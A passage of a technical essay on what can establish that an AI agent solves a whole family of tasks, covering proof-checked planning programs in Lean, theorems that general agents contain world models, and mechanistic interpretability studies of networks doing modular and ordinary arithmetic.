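3. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a Lean program that takes an instance and returns a plan.
4. The model also writes a proof that, for every valid instance, the agent can carry out each action in the plan and the last one leaves the goal true.
5. Lean's kernel checks the proof.

This produced a program with a valid proof in 12 of 13 standard domains. Earlier automatic proofs had succeeded only in simple cases, such as clearing a single block or Logistics with one vehicle. The thirteenth domain may still have a general program.

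Nobody has to trust GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, because the kernel would reject a proof that contained a mistake. The guarantee covers only the program GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. The model could still write a faulty program for another domain, or make mistakes if asked for a plan directly.

The theorem also sets no limit on running time or plan length. For Blocksworld, one could require that the plan for a puzzle with n blocks have at most 2n moves, and the model would then have to prove that too. Without such a bound, the theorem establishes a uniform method but not a bounded one.

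### Describing the family

A proof covers only the instances that fit the formal description, and PDDL has no way to describe a set of instances. In most planning research, the set is implicit in a list of examples or in the code that generates them. The standard Spanner generator, for example, always creates a one-way path with all the usable spanners between the start and the nuts. The strategy of picking up every spanner on the way depends on this layout. A proof that this strategy works would still be correct if other instances had branching paths, but it would not apply to them.

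Errors in the description can make a proof worthless or impossible. If two constraints contradicted each other, no instance would satisfy them, and a theorem about "every valid instance" would be true of any program. If the constraints allowed instances that have no solution, no proof could exist, because no program can solve those instances. Lean cannot check that the description matches the tasks people care about, so people have to do it themselves, though this is usually easier than checking the program.

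### Policies that a network cannot express

Some domains have a general policy that the chosen kind of network cannot represent. In Logistics, for example, the agent has to know whether the vehicle carrying a package is already in the package's destination city. Defining this property takes a logic that can refer to three objects at a time. The usual graph neural networks can express only properties definable in a logic that refers to two, so more training would not help.

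Ståhlberg and colleagues confirmed this by changing the input. One of their networks solved 8 of 22 Logistics tests (36%). When they added a fact stating whether each package was in the right city, the success rate rose to 91%. It reached 100% when they also changed the training objective from finding short plans to reaching the goal without going in circles. The number of update rounds is another limit. A network with 30 rounds cannot measure a distance of more than 30 steps, so it may not reach a more distant reward in a large grid.

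The lookahead search that Aichmüller and colleagues used avoids part of this problem, because the network no longer has to make every small decision. It solved 88 of 90 instances in Satellite, a domain that also needs more than the two-object logic. A program in Python or Lean is not limited to that logic, but no rewriting can help if the family itself is too hard, as unrestricted Sokoban probably is for any fast policy.

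### Everyday tasks

Most tasks people give AI agents have no formal description. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a booking. Nobody has a complete list of the requests customers might write, the pages the airline's website might show, or the effects of each click, and the website may change next month. Even the goal can be unclear, since the customer might prefer to change the date if a refund is impossible.

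Planning researchers usually assume that these things are known. Ståhlberg and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which requires knowing where each possible action would lead before choosing one. A proof also depends on actions having the effects stated in the domain description. If a real gripper sometimes drops a block onto the wrong tower, Φ can rise, and the proof no longer guarantees that the robot will finish within 2n − 2 moves.

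Developers can still prove that a program does part of an everyday task correctly. For example, the rules for calculating a refund may be precise enough that developers can write a program and prove it correct for every fare and date. The agent would then need tests only for the remaining steps, such as understanding the customer's message and entering the right booking into the program.

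## What follows if one agent meets one bound on a whole family of goals?

The proofs in the previous section derive a guarantee about a policy from what each action does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reason in the opposite direction. They assume that an agent meets one bound on a whole family of goals and prove that one can work out what each action does from the agent's choices, to within a known error.

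The result from Richens and colleagues bears on an old disagreement about how to build agents. Some agents plan using a learned world model, which here means a set of predictions about what will happen after each action. Model-free agents instead learn directly which actions work. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can observe the world directly. Richens and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently general agent must learn the information in a world model, however the agent is designed.

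### One policy for every goal

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

To meet a sub-goal, the agent must bring about one of a set of situations now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can combine sub-goals in sequence, as alternatives, or both. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

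A bounded goal-conditioned agent is a single policy that accepts any goal ψ of depth up to n and satisfies

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best possible probability of achieving ψ)

If the best possible policy achieves a goal 40% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to achieve it at least 36% of the time. The same δ applies to every goal, so this is a version of claim 4 (one agent meets one bound on every task) in which the bound limits relative failure. It doesn't limit the number of steps, because "eventually" has no deadline. It also doesn't require the agent to be reliable. If even the best policy achieves a goal only once in 1,000 attempts, a success rate of nine in 10,000 is enough.

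Separate specialists tested on separate goals do not meet this definition, which requires a single policy for all the goals. They also never face the decision the proof depends on. One specialist may be as good as possible at repairing machines and another at finding engineers, without either knowing which plan is more likely to work today. A single agent given the either-or goal has to choose between the two plans.

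### Reading a probability from a series of choices

Suppose a robot can press a stiff button that works 70% of the time, and an evaluator wants to learn this figure from the robot's choices. The evaluator gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- Raise the left arm, then press the button ten times, with at most k presses working.
- Raise the right arm, then press the button ten times, with more than k presses working.

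The robot cannot influence how many presses work, so it can only bet on the likelier alternative. The arm it raises shows which alternative it bet on. The evaluator repeats the question with different values of k.

| k | Chance that at most k presses work | Chance that more than k work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal robot raises its right arm for every k up to 6 and its left arm from 7 onwards. The evaluator divides the switching point by the number of presses and gets 7/10, or 70%.

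A robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point. If it raised its left arm at k = 6, it would succeed at most 35% of the time, but the definition requires at least 58%. With δ = 0.5, either arm is acceptable at k = 6 and k = 7, so the robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8. The evaluator's estimate would then be between 60% and 80%.

Richens and colleagues prove that this works for every combination of state, action and next state. Because the agent can always get back to the starting state, it can try the action as many times as the goal requires. The number of times a given outcome occurs then follows the same distribution as the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The agent's switching point must lie near the middle of that distribution, so it gives an estimate of the probability.

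### How accurate is the recovered model?

Each try uses two sub-goals, one for returning and acting and one for the outcome, and the opening signal adds one more. A goal with N tries therefore has depth n = 2N + 1. With P for the true transition probability and P̂ for the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.105 at depth 51 (25 tries) and 0.053 at depth 201 (100 tries), so quadrupling the number of tries halves the bound. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may have only a tenth of the best possible success rate, has an error bound of 0.158 at depth 201 and 0.053 at depth 1,801. An agent that often fails must therefore still have accurate information about its environment if its δ holds for long enough goals. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n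 + 1/n.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If an action causes a breakdown once in 1,000 times, the bound at depth 201 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0033, more than three times the breakdown's probability. The agent could treat the breakdown as impossible and still meet its bound. An evaluator therefore cannot use the theorem to infer that a capable agent knows about rare accidents.

An agent that pursues only immediate goals may need no world model. Suppose one button works 90% of the time and another 80%. An agent that wants a button to work at the next step presses the first, but it would make the same choice if the figures were 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal choices on such goals cannot be used to bound the transition probabilities. Their proof considers an environment in which every action has the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the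 probabilities are.

### Agents that fail completely on some goals

Real agents usually have some goals they always fail, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. Richens and colleagues tested whether a simplified version of their method still works for such agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. With every amount of experience, the agents failed completely on some goals. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities.

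| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The method recovered fairly accurate models from the experienced agents, which performed well on average despite poor worst-case performance. Longer goals barely helped with the least experienced agents, probably because the questions measure what the agent believes. With 100 state-action pairs, 500 steps give the agent only about five tries at each, so its beliefs are inaccurate no matter how precisely they are measured.

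Every agent in this experiment learned an explicit world model and planned with it. The results show that the recovery method can find an existing model using only the agents' choices, but not whether a model-free agent would develop one.

### What a small set of goals can establish

The definition covers every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only about n of them for each transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions, one for each combination of state, action and next state. With 100 tries per goal and 100 values of k, an evaluator would need 200,000 goals to recover them all. Richens and colleagues suggest finding each switching point by repeatedly halving the range, which cuts this to about 14,000. The full family is far larger, because a single sub-goal can name any of about 10^30 subsets of the 100 state-action pairs.

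A manageable number of tests can therefore determine an agent's implied world model, but they do not establish that the agent is competent at the remaining goals. An agent could handle all 200,000 either-or goals as well as possible and do nothing when given any other goal. Its choices would determine an accurate model of the whole environment, yet it would stay where it is when simply asked to go to another state.

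Richens and colleagues say that success on such sets of simple tasks implies enough knowledge to generalise "in principle" to any task. Somebody could extract the agent's model and give it to a planning program, but the combination would be a new agent. Richens and colleagues also suggest that training on these tasks might produce agents that generalise widely. That is plausible, but like any claim about held-out tasks, it has to be tested on other goals.

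The recovery method uses only the first action for each goal. A robot that raises the correct arm and then wanders off produces the same result as one that goes on to press the button. To check that an agent meets its bound even on the chosen goals, evaluators have to watch repeated, complete attempts.

The theorem is more useful for refuting a claim that an agent meets the bound. Suppose an action is known to succeed half the time, but an agent's choices over 100 tries imply a success rate of 70%. The error of 0.2 is well above the limit of 0.053, so the agent does not meet the bound with δ = 0.1 at depth 201. One choice is enough to disprove the claim about the whole family. At k = 69, the agent bet on more than 69 successes in 100 tries, which happens in about one of every 25,000 sets of 100 tries.

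### Small shortfalls at greater depth

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent meets a uniform bound of this kind. An online shopping agent may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in or submitting an order. It can handle those steps well while knowing little about the rest of the website, but a worst-case bound depends on its weakest step, even if that step hardly matters.

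They also prove that no non-optimal Markovian policy keeps one failure bound at every depth. A Markovian policy chooses from the current state and the goal, without remembering how it got there. The proof takes a goal on which the policy falls short of the best possible success rate by a share γ. It then builds a longer goal that requires the agent to achieve the original one N times, returning to the start in between. The agent's success rate, relative to the best possible, is then below

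(1 − γ)^N

With a shortfall of 1% per sub-goal, relative success falls to just under half after 69 sub-goals (0.99^69 ≈ 0.4998). The table shows how many sub-goals it takes for relative success to fall below each of three levels.

| Shortfall per sub-goal | Below 90% | Below 50% | Below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 14 | 45 |
| 1% | 11 | 69 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 106 | 693 | 2,302 |

Lu and colleagues call this a "fundamental impossibility", but it applies only when depth can grow without limit. In the table, an agent with a shortfall of 0.1% per sub-goal stays above 90% for 105 sub-goals, so a bound with δ = 0.1 remains possible up to that depth. Richens and colleagues fix the depth in advance, so the two results are compatible.

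The proof also assumes that the agent handles each repetition as it would the original goal alone. A goal-conditioned agent receives the whole long goal, so it might act differently. Without memory, it could do worse than the formula suggests. Suppose a robot starts in a hall and has to visit the kitchen, return to the hall and then go to the garden. In the hall, the right direction depends on whether the robot has already been to the kitchen. A Markovian policy cannot remember this, but the agents that Richens and colleagues define may use their full history.

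Optimal policies are exempt, including the Blocksworld rule. It always reaches its goal, so its shortfall in success is zero and stays zero with repetition. The rule wastes moves, but this definition of success does not count moves.

### Checking one transition at a time

In place of a bound on the whole family, Lu and colleagues propose certificates for single transitions. Their procedure works as follows:

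1. It offers the agent goals with two alternatives, such as exactly 50 or exactly 51 successes in 100 tries.
2. Each choice implies an upper or lower limit on the transition probability, assuming the agent meets its bound for that goal.
3. The procedure compares the true probability with these limits. If it lies between them and the agent switched from one alternative to the other, the transition receives a certificate and an estimate.

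For certified transitions with δ below 0.5, the error after N tries is at most

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.055 after 25 tries and 0.037 after 100, compared with 0.105 and 0.053 from the earlier formula. But the second term does not shrink with more tries, so the bound never falls below 0.031. Beyond about 240 tries, the earlier formula gives the lower figure. This is because neighbouring totals are almost equally likely. With a fair coin, 51 heads in 100 tosses is only 2% less likely than 50, so an agent with a 10% tolerance may choose either.

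The procedure takes the true transition probability as an input. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest getting the probability from a simulator, recorded data or direct measurement. A certificate therefore comes from checking the agent's choices against a known answer. This can be worthwhile for a critical step that a developer can simulate, but it provides no information about steps nobody has measured. Like the original method, the procedure uses only the agent's first actions and does not check whether the agent can carry out its choice.

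The test used agents trained with 4,000 random steps in another environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The table shows the share of transitions that received certificates.

| Tolerated shortfall δ | 25 tries | 100 tries | 400 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.15 | 53.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

Most transitions failed, which supports the view that an agent's knowledge is patchy. The certified estimates were more accurate than the rest, but this comparison is partly circular because the procedure used the true probabilities to decide which estimates to keep.

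Lu and colleagues gave a more practical illustration in a maze with 625 positions, where they put a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reached the key and the door by a nearly direct route, but it repeatedly walked into walls on the way to the pen and paper. They placed this single pair of tasks by hand, so the example shows what a certificate might predict but not how often the prediction is right.

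Another result is harder to reconcile with the theory. In an environment based on Atari games, with δ = 0.01, the average error rose from 0.028 at the shortest setting to 0.053 at the longest (100 tries). The theorem limits the error of certified transitions to about 0.01 at that length. Either the average includes uncertified transitions, or the experiment conflicts with the theorem.

### Hidden information and changed environments

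Most agents cannot see the full state of their environment. Richens and colleagues leave open what such an agent must learn about the parts it cannot see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these environments and to agents that make random choices, using a weaker requirement of generality. A general agent therefore cannot avoid learning about its environment by randomising.

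*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the worst-case bound with one on average performance, which is closer to what a benchmark measures. It proves that an agent with a low average loss on suitable bets must distinguish in its memory between any histories that lead to different predictions. It also proves that the predictions themselves can be recovered from bets with varying thresholds, but not, in general, from bets at even odds. At even odds, an agent makes the same choice whether an event has a 60% or a 90% chance of happening, so its choice reveals only which outcome is more likely.

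Some hidden differences do not matter for success. If the two mazes that look identical from the entrance both had their exits on the left, an agent could succeed without learning which one it was in. According to *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), states that an agent cannot tell apart cause an unavoidable loss only when no single action is best in all of them, and a better internal representation cannot remove that loss. The knowledge an agent needs to succeed therefore depends on its goals as well as its environment.

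A bound on every goal in one environment also does not carry over to an altered environment. Suppose a lamp and a heater always come on together. An agent can predict both perfectly without knowing whether the lamp's circuit powers the heater, and that gap affects its predictions only when someone removes the lamp. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which meets a bound across a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

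### Does the agent use the model?

The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent predicts anything. For example, a robot could store which arm to raise for each value of k and look up the answer. An evaluator could still work out from the robot's switching point that the button works 70% of the time, but the robot would only be retrieving an arm. The conference version of the paper is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), with "need" in place of "contain". "Contain" is closer to what the proof establishes, and Richens and colleagues say they have not shown how an agent uses the model, for planning or anything else.

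The result from Richens and colleagues is still stronger than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, often cited for the idea that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. They point out that a controller that always gives the same response would count as a model under the older theorem. Their own theorem recovers numerical predictions that can be compared with the real environment.

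The comparison matters because, as Lu and colleagues argue, when an agent performs badly, one can construct a different world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. A robot that keeps walking into a wall, for example, would be acting sensibly if the wall had a door there. Richens and colleagues allow for this with a second version of their theorem. If an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs, the same questions recover those beliefs, whether or not they are true.

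If an agent did plan with an accurate model, a guarantee about untested goals would follow. Suppose that, at each step, the probabilities two models give to any set of next states differ by at most Δ. Lu and colleagues prove that a policy's chance of achieving a goal within T steps then differs by at most TΔ between the models. An agent that planned perfectly with a model this close to the true one would therefore have a chance of success at most 2TΔ below the best policy's. For Δ = 0.001, that is at most 4 percentage points on every goal with a 20-step limit, including untested ones.

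Evaluators could measure Δ with a finite number of experiments, because a finite environment has finitely many transitions. They would also have to establish that the agent plans with the model for every goal. Its choices on the either-or goals cannot show this, because the robot with the stored answers makes the same choices. Evaluators would need to learn how the agent works from its code or internal mechanisms.

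## Can looking inside a network show that it uses one method?

Someone who needs a job done may not care how an agent does it. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) likewise argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks, should be defined by what it can do rather than how it does it. They argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects on the world. They rate systems by how well they perform compared with people and by how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "Competent AGI", for example, would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

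This is reasonable for judging results an agent has already produced, but it helps less with untested tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Morris and colleagues list requirements for future benchmarks but supply no set of tests that anyone could run. Even with such a set, evaluators would have to infer how the system performs on tasks outside it.

Knowing the mechanism can support that inference. A program that adds column by column and one that looks up stored sums could pass the same tests, but inspecting them would show which could handle a new sum. Morris and colleagues say in a footnote that research on the inner workings of networks may make process-based measures possible.

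Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained network to try to work out the steps that lead to an answer. A world model recovered from an agent's choices does not reveal these steps.

### A network that adds by rotation

Addition modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, nine o'clock plus seven hours is four o'clock. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37.

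In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call "grokking".

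A high score on about 8,900 new pairs rules out a table of the training answers, but it does not reveal the procedure. Nanda and colleagues found it by examining the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

1. The network turns each number a into the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. This places the numbers around a circle. The network uses five circles, each with its own value of k.
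2. It combines the two inputs with identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). This amounts to rotating by one angle and then by the other.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up the scores from the five circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

One circle would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. Several circles separate the answers more clearly. For example, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle with k = 14 but −0.99 on the circle with k = 35.

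A pattern in the weights might have no effect on the answers, so Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network to see what changed:

- Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the network's error. Removing everything except those five reduced the error by 70%.
- They replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with the values of simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy stayed the same.
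- When they removed the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines to the output, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

They also removed the five frequencies at different stages of training and measured the error on the training pairs. Early on, this made little difference, because the network relied on memorised answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it came to rely on the trigonometric method, although its results on new pairs had not yet improved. A training penalty on large weights later caused the memorised answers to fade. An evaluator who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised, even though a general method was already largely in place.

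This family of tasks is small enough to test completely, so we did not need to look inside the network to establish that it gets the answers right. The trigonometric identities hold for any modulus, but this network has angles for only 113 numbers and cannot take a 114th as input, so it carries out the method at only one size, like a circuit built for 10-bit inputs.

### The same score from different algorithms

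Other networks use this kind of method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. But a perfect score on modular addition does not imply that a network works this way.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar transformers on addition modulo 59, and both reached perfect accuracy. One used rotation, which they call the Clock algorithm. In the other, they had fixed the attention mechanism to give every input equal weight, and this network learned a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

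The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line that joins 2 and 8. The line therefore identifies the sum. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

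Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to test their explanation. When they removed all but one circle from the Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every answer wrong when the two numbers were certain distances apart. Its accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with all six. The Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on the distance between the numbers.

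Each circle in the Pizza network would fail on some pairs if used alone, but the circles are weak on different pairs, so together they succeed on all of them. The network still counts as a uniform method because the definition applies to the whole network, which is one fixed procedure that solves the entire family.

An explanation of one network may not apply to the next. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs met their criterion for arranging the numbers in circles. Among those with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left detailed analysis of these networks to future work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that one abstract algorithm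 underlies circuits that look different. If so, some of this variety is in how the networks carry out the same algorithm.

Researchers may also miss a simple method because they use the wrong tools. Networks that learned modular multiplication appeared to use all the available frequencies, which suggested a more complicated algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent complexity came from the analysis. The networks convert multiplication into addition, and only a few frequencies matter when the analysis uses a mathematical form suited to multiplication.

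The conversion works like logarithms. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number except zero. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 is 5 modulo 7. A network could then have had a tidy general method for years without its investigators recognising it, so a failed search for a mechanism is weak evidence that there is none.

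### Language models that combine rules of thumb

Language models trained on ordinary text seem to do arithmetic less tidily. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues located the parts of several language models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, that contribute most to short calculations. Many of the important neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as a first number within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit it. For 47 + 38, for example, some neurons might favour answers in the eighties and others answers that end in 5, so that only 85 gets support from both.

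Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off the neurons associated with one pattern. Accuracy fell more on calculations that fitted the pattern than on others. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the sum along one pathway. Along another, it uses the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these lead to 95. Anthropic's researchers checked diagrams of these pathways by suppressing groups of internal features and observing whether the rest of the calculation changed as expected. When they asked Claude how it had done the sum, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so a model's own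 account is poor evidence of its method.

This mechanism does allow a prediction about untested sums. The last digit and an estimate determine the answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5, because only one number that close has the right last digit. Estimating that closely is easy for two-digit numbers, but for ten-digit numbers the estimate would have to be within 5 of a total of about ten billion. Unless the model has further pathways for the digits in between, it will fail on long sums when it answers directly, even if it gets every two-digit sum right.

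Both studies examined models that are now well behind the best ones. Newer models may have better mechanisms, and they often write out their working before they answer, so part of the procedure is in the text rather than in a single pass through the network.

### Proving accuracy without running every input

An explanation of a network can be roughly right and still miss important details. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all inputs, and they try to do so with much less computation than running the network on every input.

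Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The networks give larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copy the number with the most attention.

The simplest proof runs the network on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 5, 20, 9, 14. The proof checks simpler inputs that have the same largest number and the same last number, but at most one other value, such as 5, 20, 5, 14 and 9, 20, 9, 14. If the network outputs 20 on all the relevant simple inputs, it must also output 20 on the original. The same simple input can be used for many original inputs, so there are far fewer cases to check.

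Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only the simple inputs | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
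| Use the fuller explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without one fact about how the scores vary | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column shows how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, even if the explanation's assumptions are correct. Running every input requires no assumptions, so it leaves 64 output scores to measure for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or 2³⁰ in total. Checking only the simple inputs leaves about 16,000.

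The length of a proof of a network's accuracy can help show whether the network uses one method. If the network were a table of 16.8 million unrelated answers, a proof would have to check each answer separately. A proof can cover millions of inputs with far fewer checks only if the network treats those inputs in a common way. The shorter the proof and the higher the accuracy it establishes, the more of the behaviour a single mechanism explains. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity. A long proof is harder to interpret, because a shorter one may exist that nobody has found.

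The table also shows that shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy. Cutting the computation from 34 million operations to 2 million lowered the proved accuracy from 95% to 70%, although the networks had not changed. A proof must cover the worst case for anything left uncalculated. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the proof had to allow for all the errors combining in the most harmful way, which made the bound worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

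Better understanding can partly make up for this. The last two proofs in the table need about the same computation, but one also uses the fact that some of the network's scores vary a lot with one input and very little with another, which doubles the accuracy the proof can establish. Some of the short proofs also gave better bounds for networks that fitted the simple explanation more closely.

If all inputs are equally likely, a proof of 95.3% accuracy establishes claim 3 (success on a random task with high probability) with no risk of an unlucky sample. No proof could establish claim 4 (success on every task) for these networks, because a network with 99.92% accuracy fails on about 13,000 inputs. The networks make these mistakes even though they have a recognisable general method.

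An evaluator who wants only the average would get a closer estimate than 95.3% from a random test of a few thousand inputs. The proof becomes more attractive when running every input would take too much computation and the evaluator will not accept any sampling error. With ten numbers in each input instead of four, running every input takes about 170 billion times as much computation, while the proof based on simple inputs takes only about six times as much by the researchers' formula. Each input length still needs its own network and its own proof.

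### A machine that can run any procedure

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves that a language model can carry out any algorithm, given enough time and memory. This might seem to settle the question for language models.

The proof uses a simple machine called a Lag system. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a fixed rule, and deletes the first symbol. One such system has 1,857 rules and can simulate any computer program. Lewandowski and colleagues found a prompt that made Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct follow all 1,857 rules correctly. Ordinary code feeds the model the next two symbols and adds the model's output to the string.

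These 1,857 passed tests support a conclusion about infinitely many computations, because every computation, however long, consists of the same steps, and the tests cover all of them. The researchers also removed chance from the model's output, so if the model follows a rule correctly once, it will do so every time. Few benchmarks have this structure. A test of 1,857 bookings or programming tasks does not cover every step that a new task might require.

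The result holds even for untrained networks. Lewandowski and colleagues left the networks' random weights unchanged and trained only a codebook, which translates the symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. If the network was large enough, they could find a codebook that made it follow every rule. The size needed depended on the type of network.

An untrained network has not learned to plan or to stack blocks. Similarly, a new laptop can run any chess program but cannot play chess until someone installs one. The universality result guarantees that for every computable procedure, some prompt makes the model carry it out. That prompt may have to contain the whole procedure and can differ for every task, whereas a general method requires one prompt for all tasks.

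Lewandowski and colleagues argue that failures at planning or mathematics do not show an inherent limit on what language models can compute, and can in principle count as failures to find the right prompt. This is a fair reply to the claim that such models could never plan, but an evaluator wants to know what an agent does with the prompt it has. Lewandowski and colleagues make a similar distinction when they conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", or how easily people can find a prompt that works, and not the range of things it can compute.

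### From small networks to large ones

Scale is the most obvious obstacle to using these methods on current agents. Each network that Gross and colleagues studied picks the largest of four numbers and has 8,320 weights, calculated from the dimensions they give. Llama 3 8B has about a million times as many weights and does a far wider range of tasks. Nanda and colleagues report that even their small network took a lot of manual work to analyze, and they think larger models will need automated methods.

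An explanation may also cover only part of what a network does. The trigonometric formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the output scores of Nanda and colleagues' network. They could check that the remaining 5% did no harm because they could run all 12,769 pairs. In a large model, the unexplained part might determine the answer on rare inputs that nobody has run. Interventions have the same weakness, because they show which parts matter on the inputs tested, and a different mechanism may take over on others. Finding a general method in a network therefore doesn't prove that the network solves every task, unless someone also shows that nothing else in it ever overrides the method.

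However, a uniform method need not be a tidy algorithm. If a fixed collection of heuristics gives the right sum for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, it is a uniform method for those 10,000 tasks, and an evaluator can check them all. The method is also bounded, because a standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces.

Rules of thumb can even cover an infinite family if their conditions are general enough. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, repeats an old objection that agents that only follow condition-action rules can act only in situations somebody considered in advance. The Blocksworld rule is a counterexample because it names no particular block.

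Arithmetic can work the same way when a model writes out its steps. Schoolbook addition, like schoolbook multiplication, needs only a small table, which contains the 200 sums of two digits with or without a carried one. A model could use heuristics for all 200 and still add long numbers correctly, as long as it always moves to the correct column and copies the carry correctly. Inspecting the network could help confirm that the 200 cases are right, but the evaluator also has to check how the model keeps its place. If it loses its place once in 1,000 columns on average, it will add two 1,000-digit numbers correctly only about 37% of the time.
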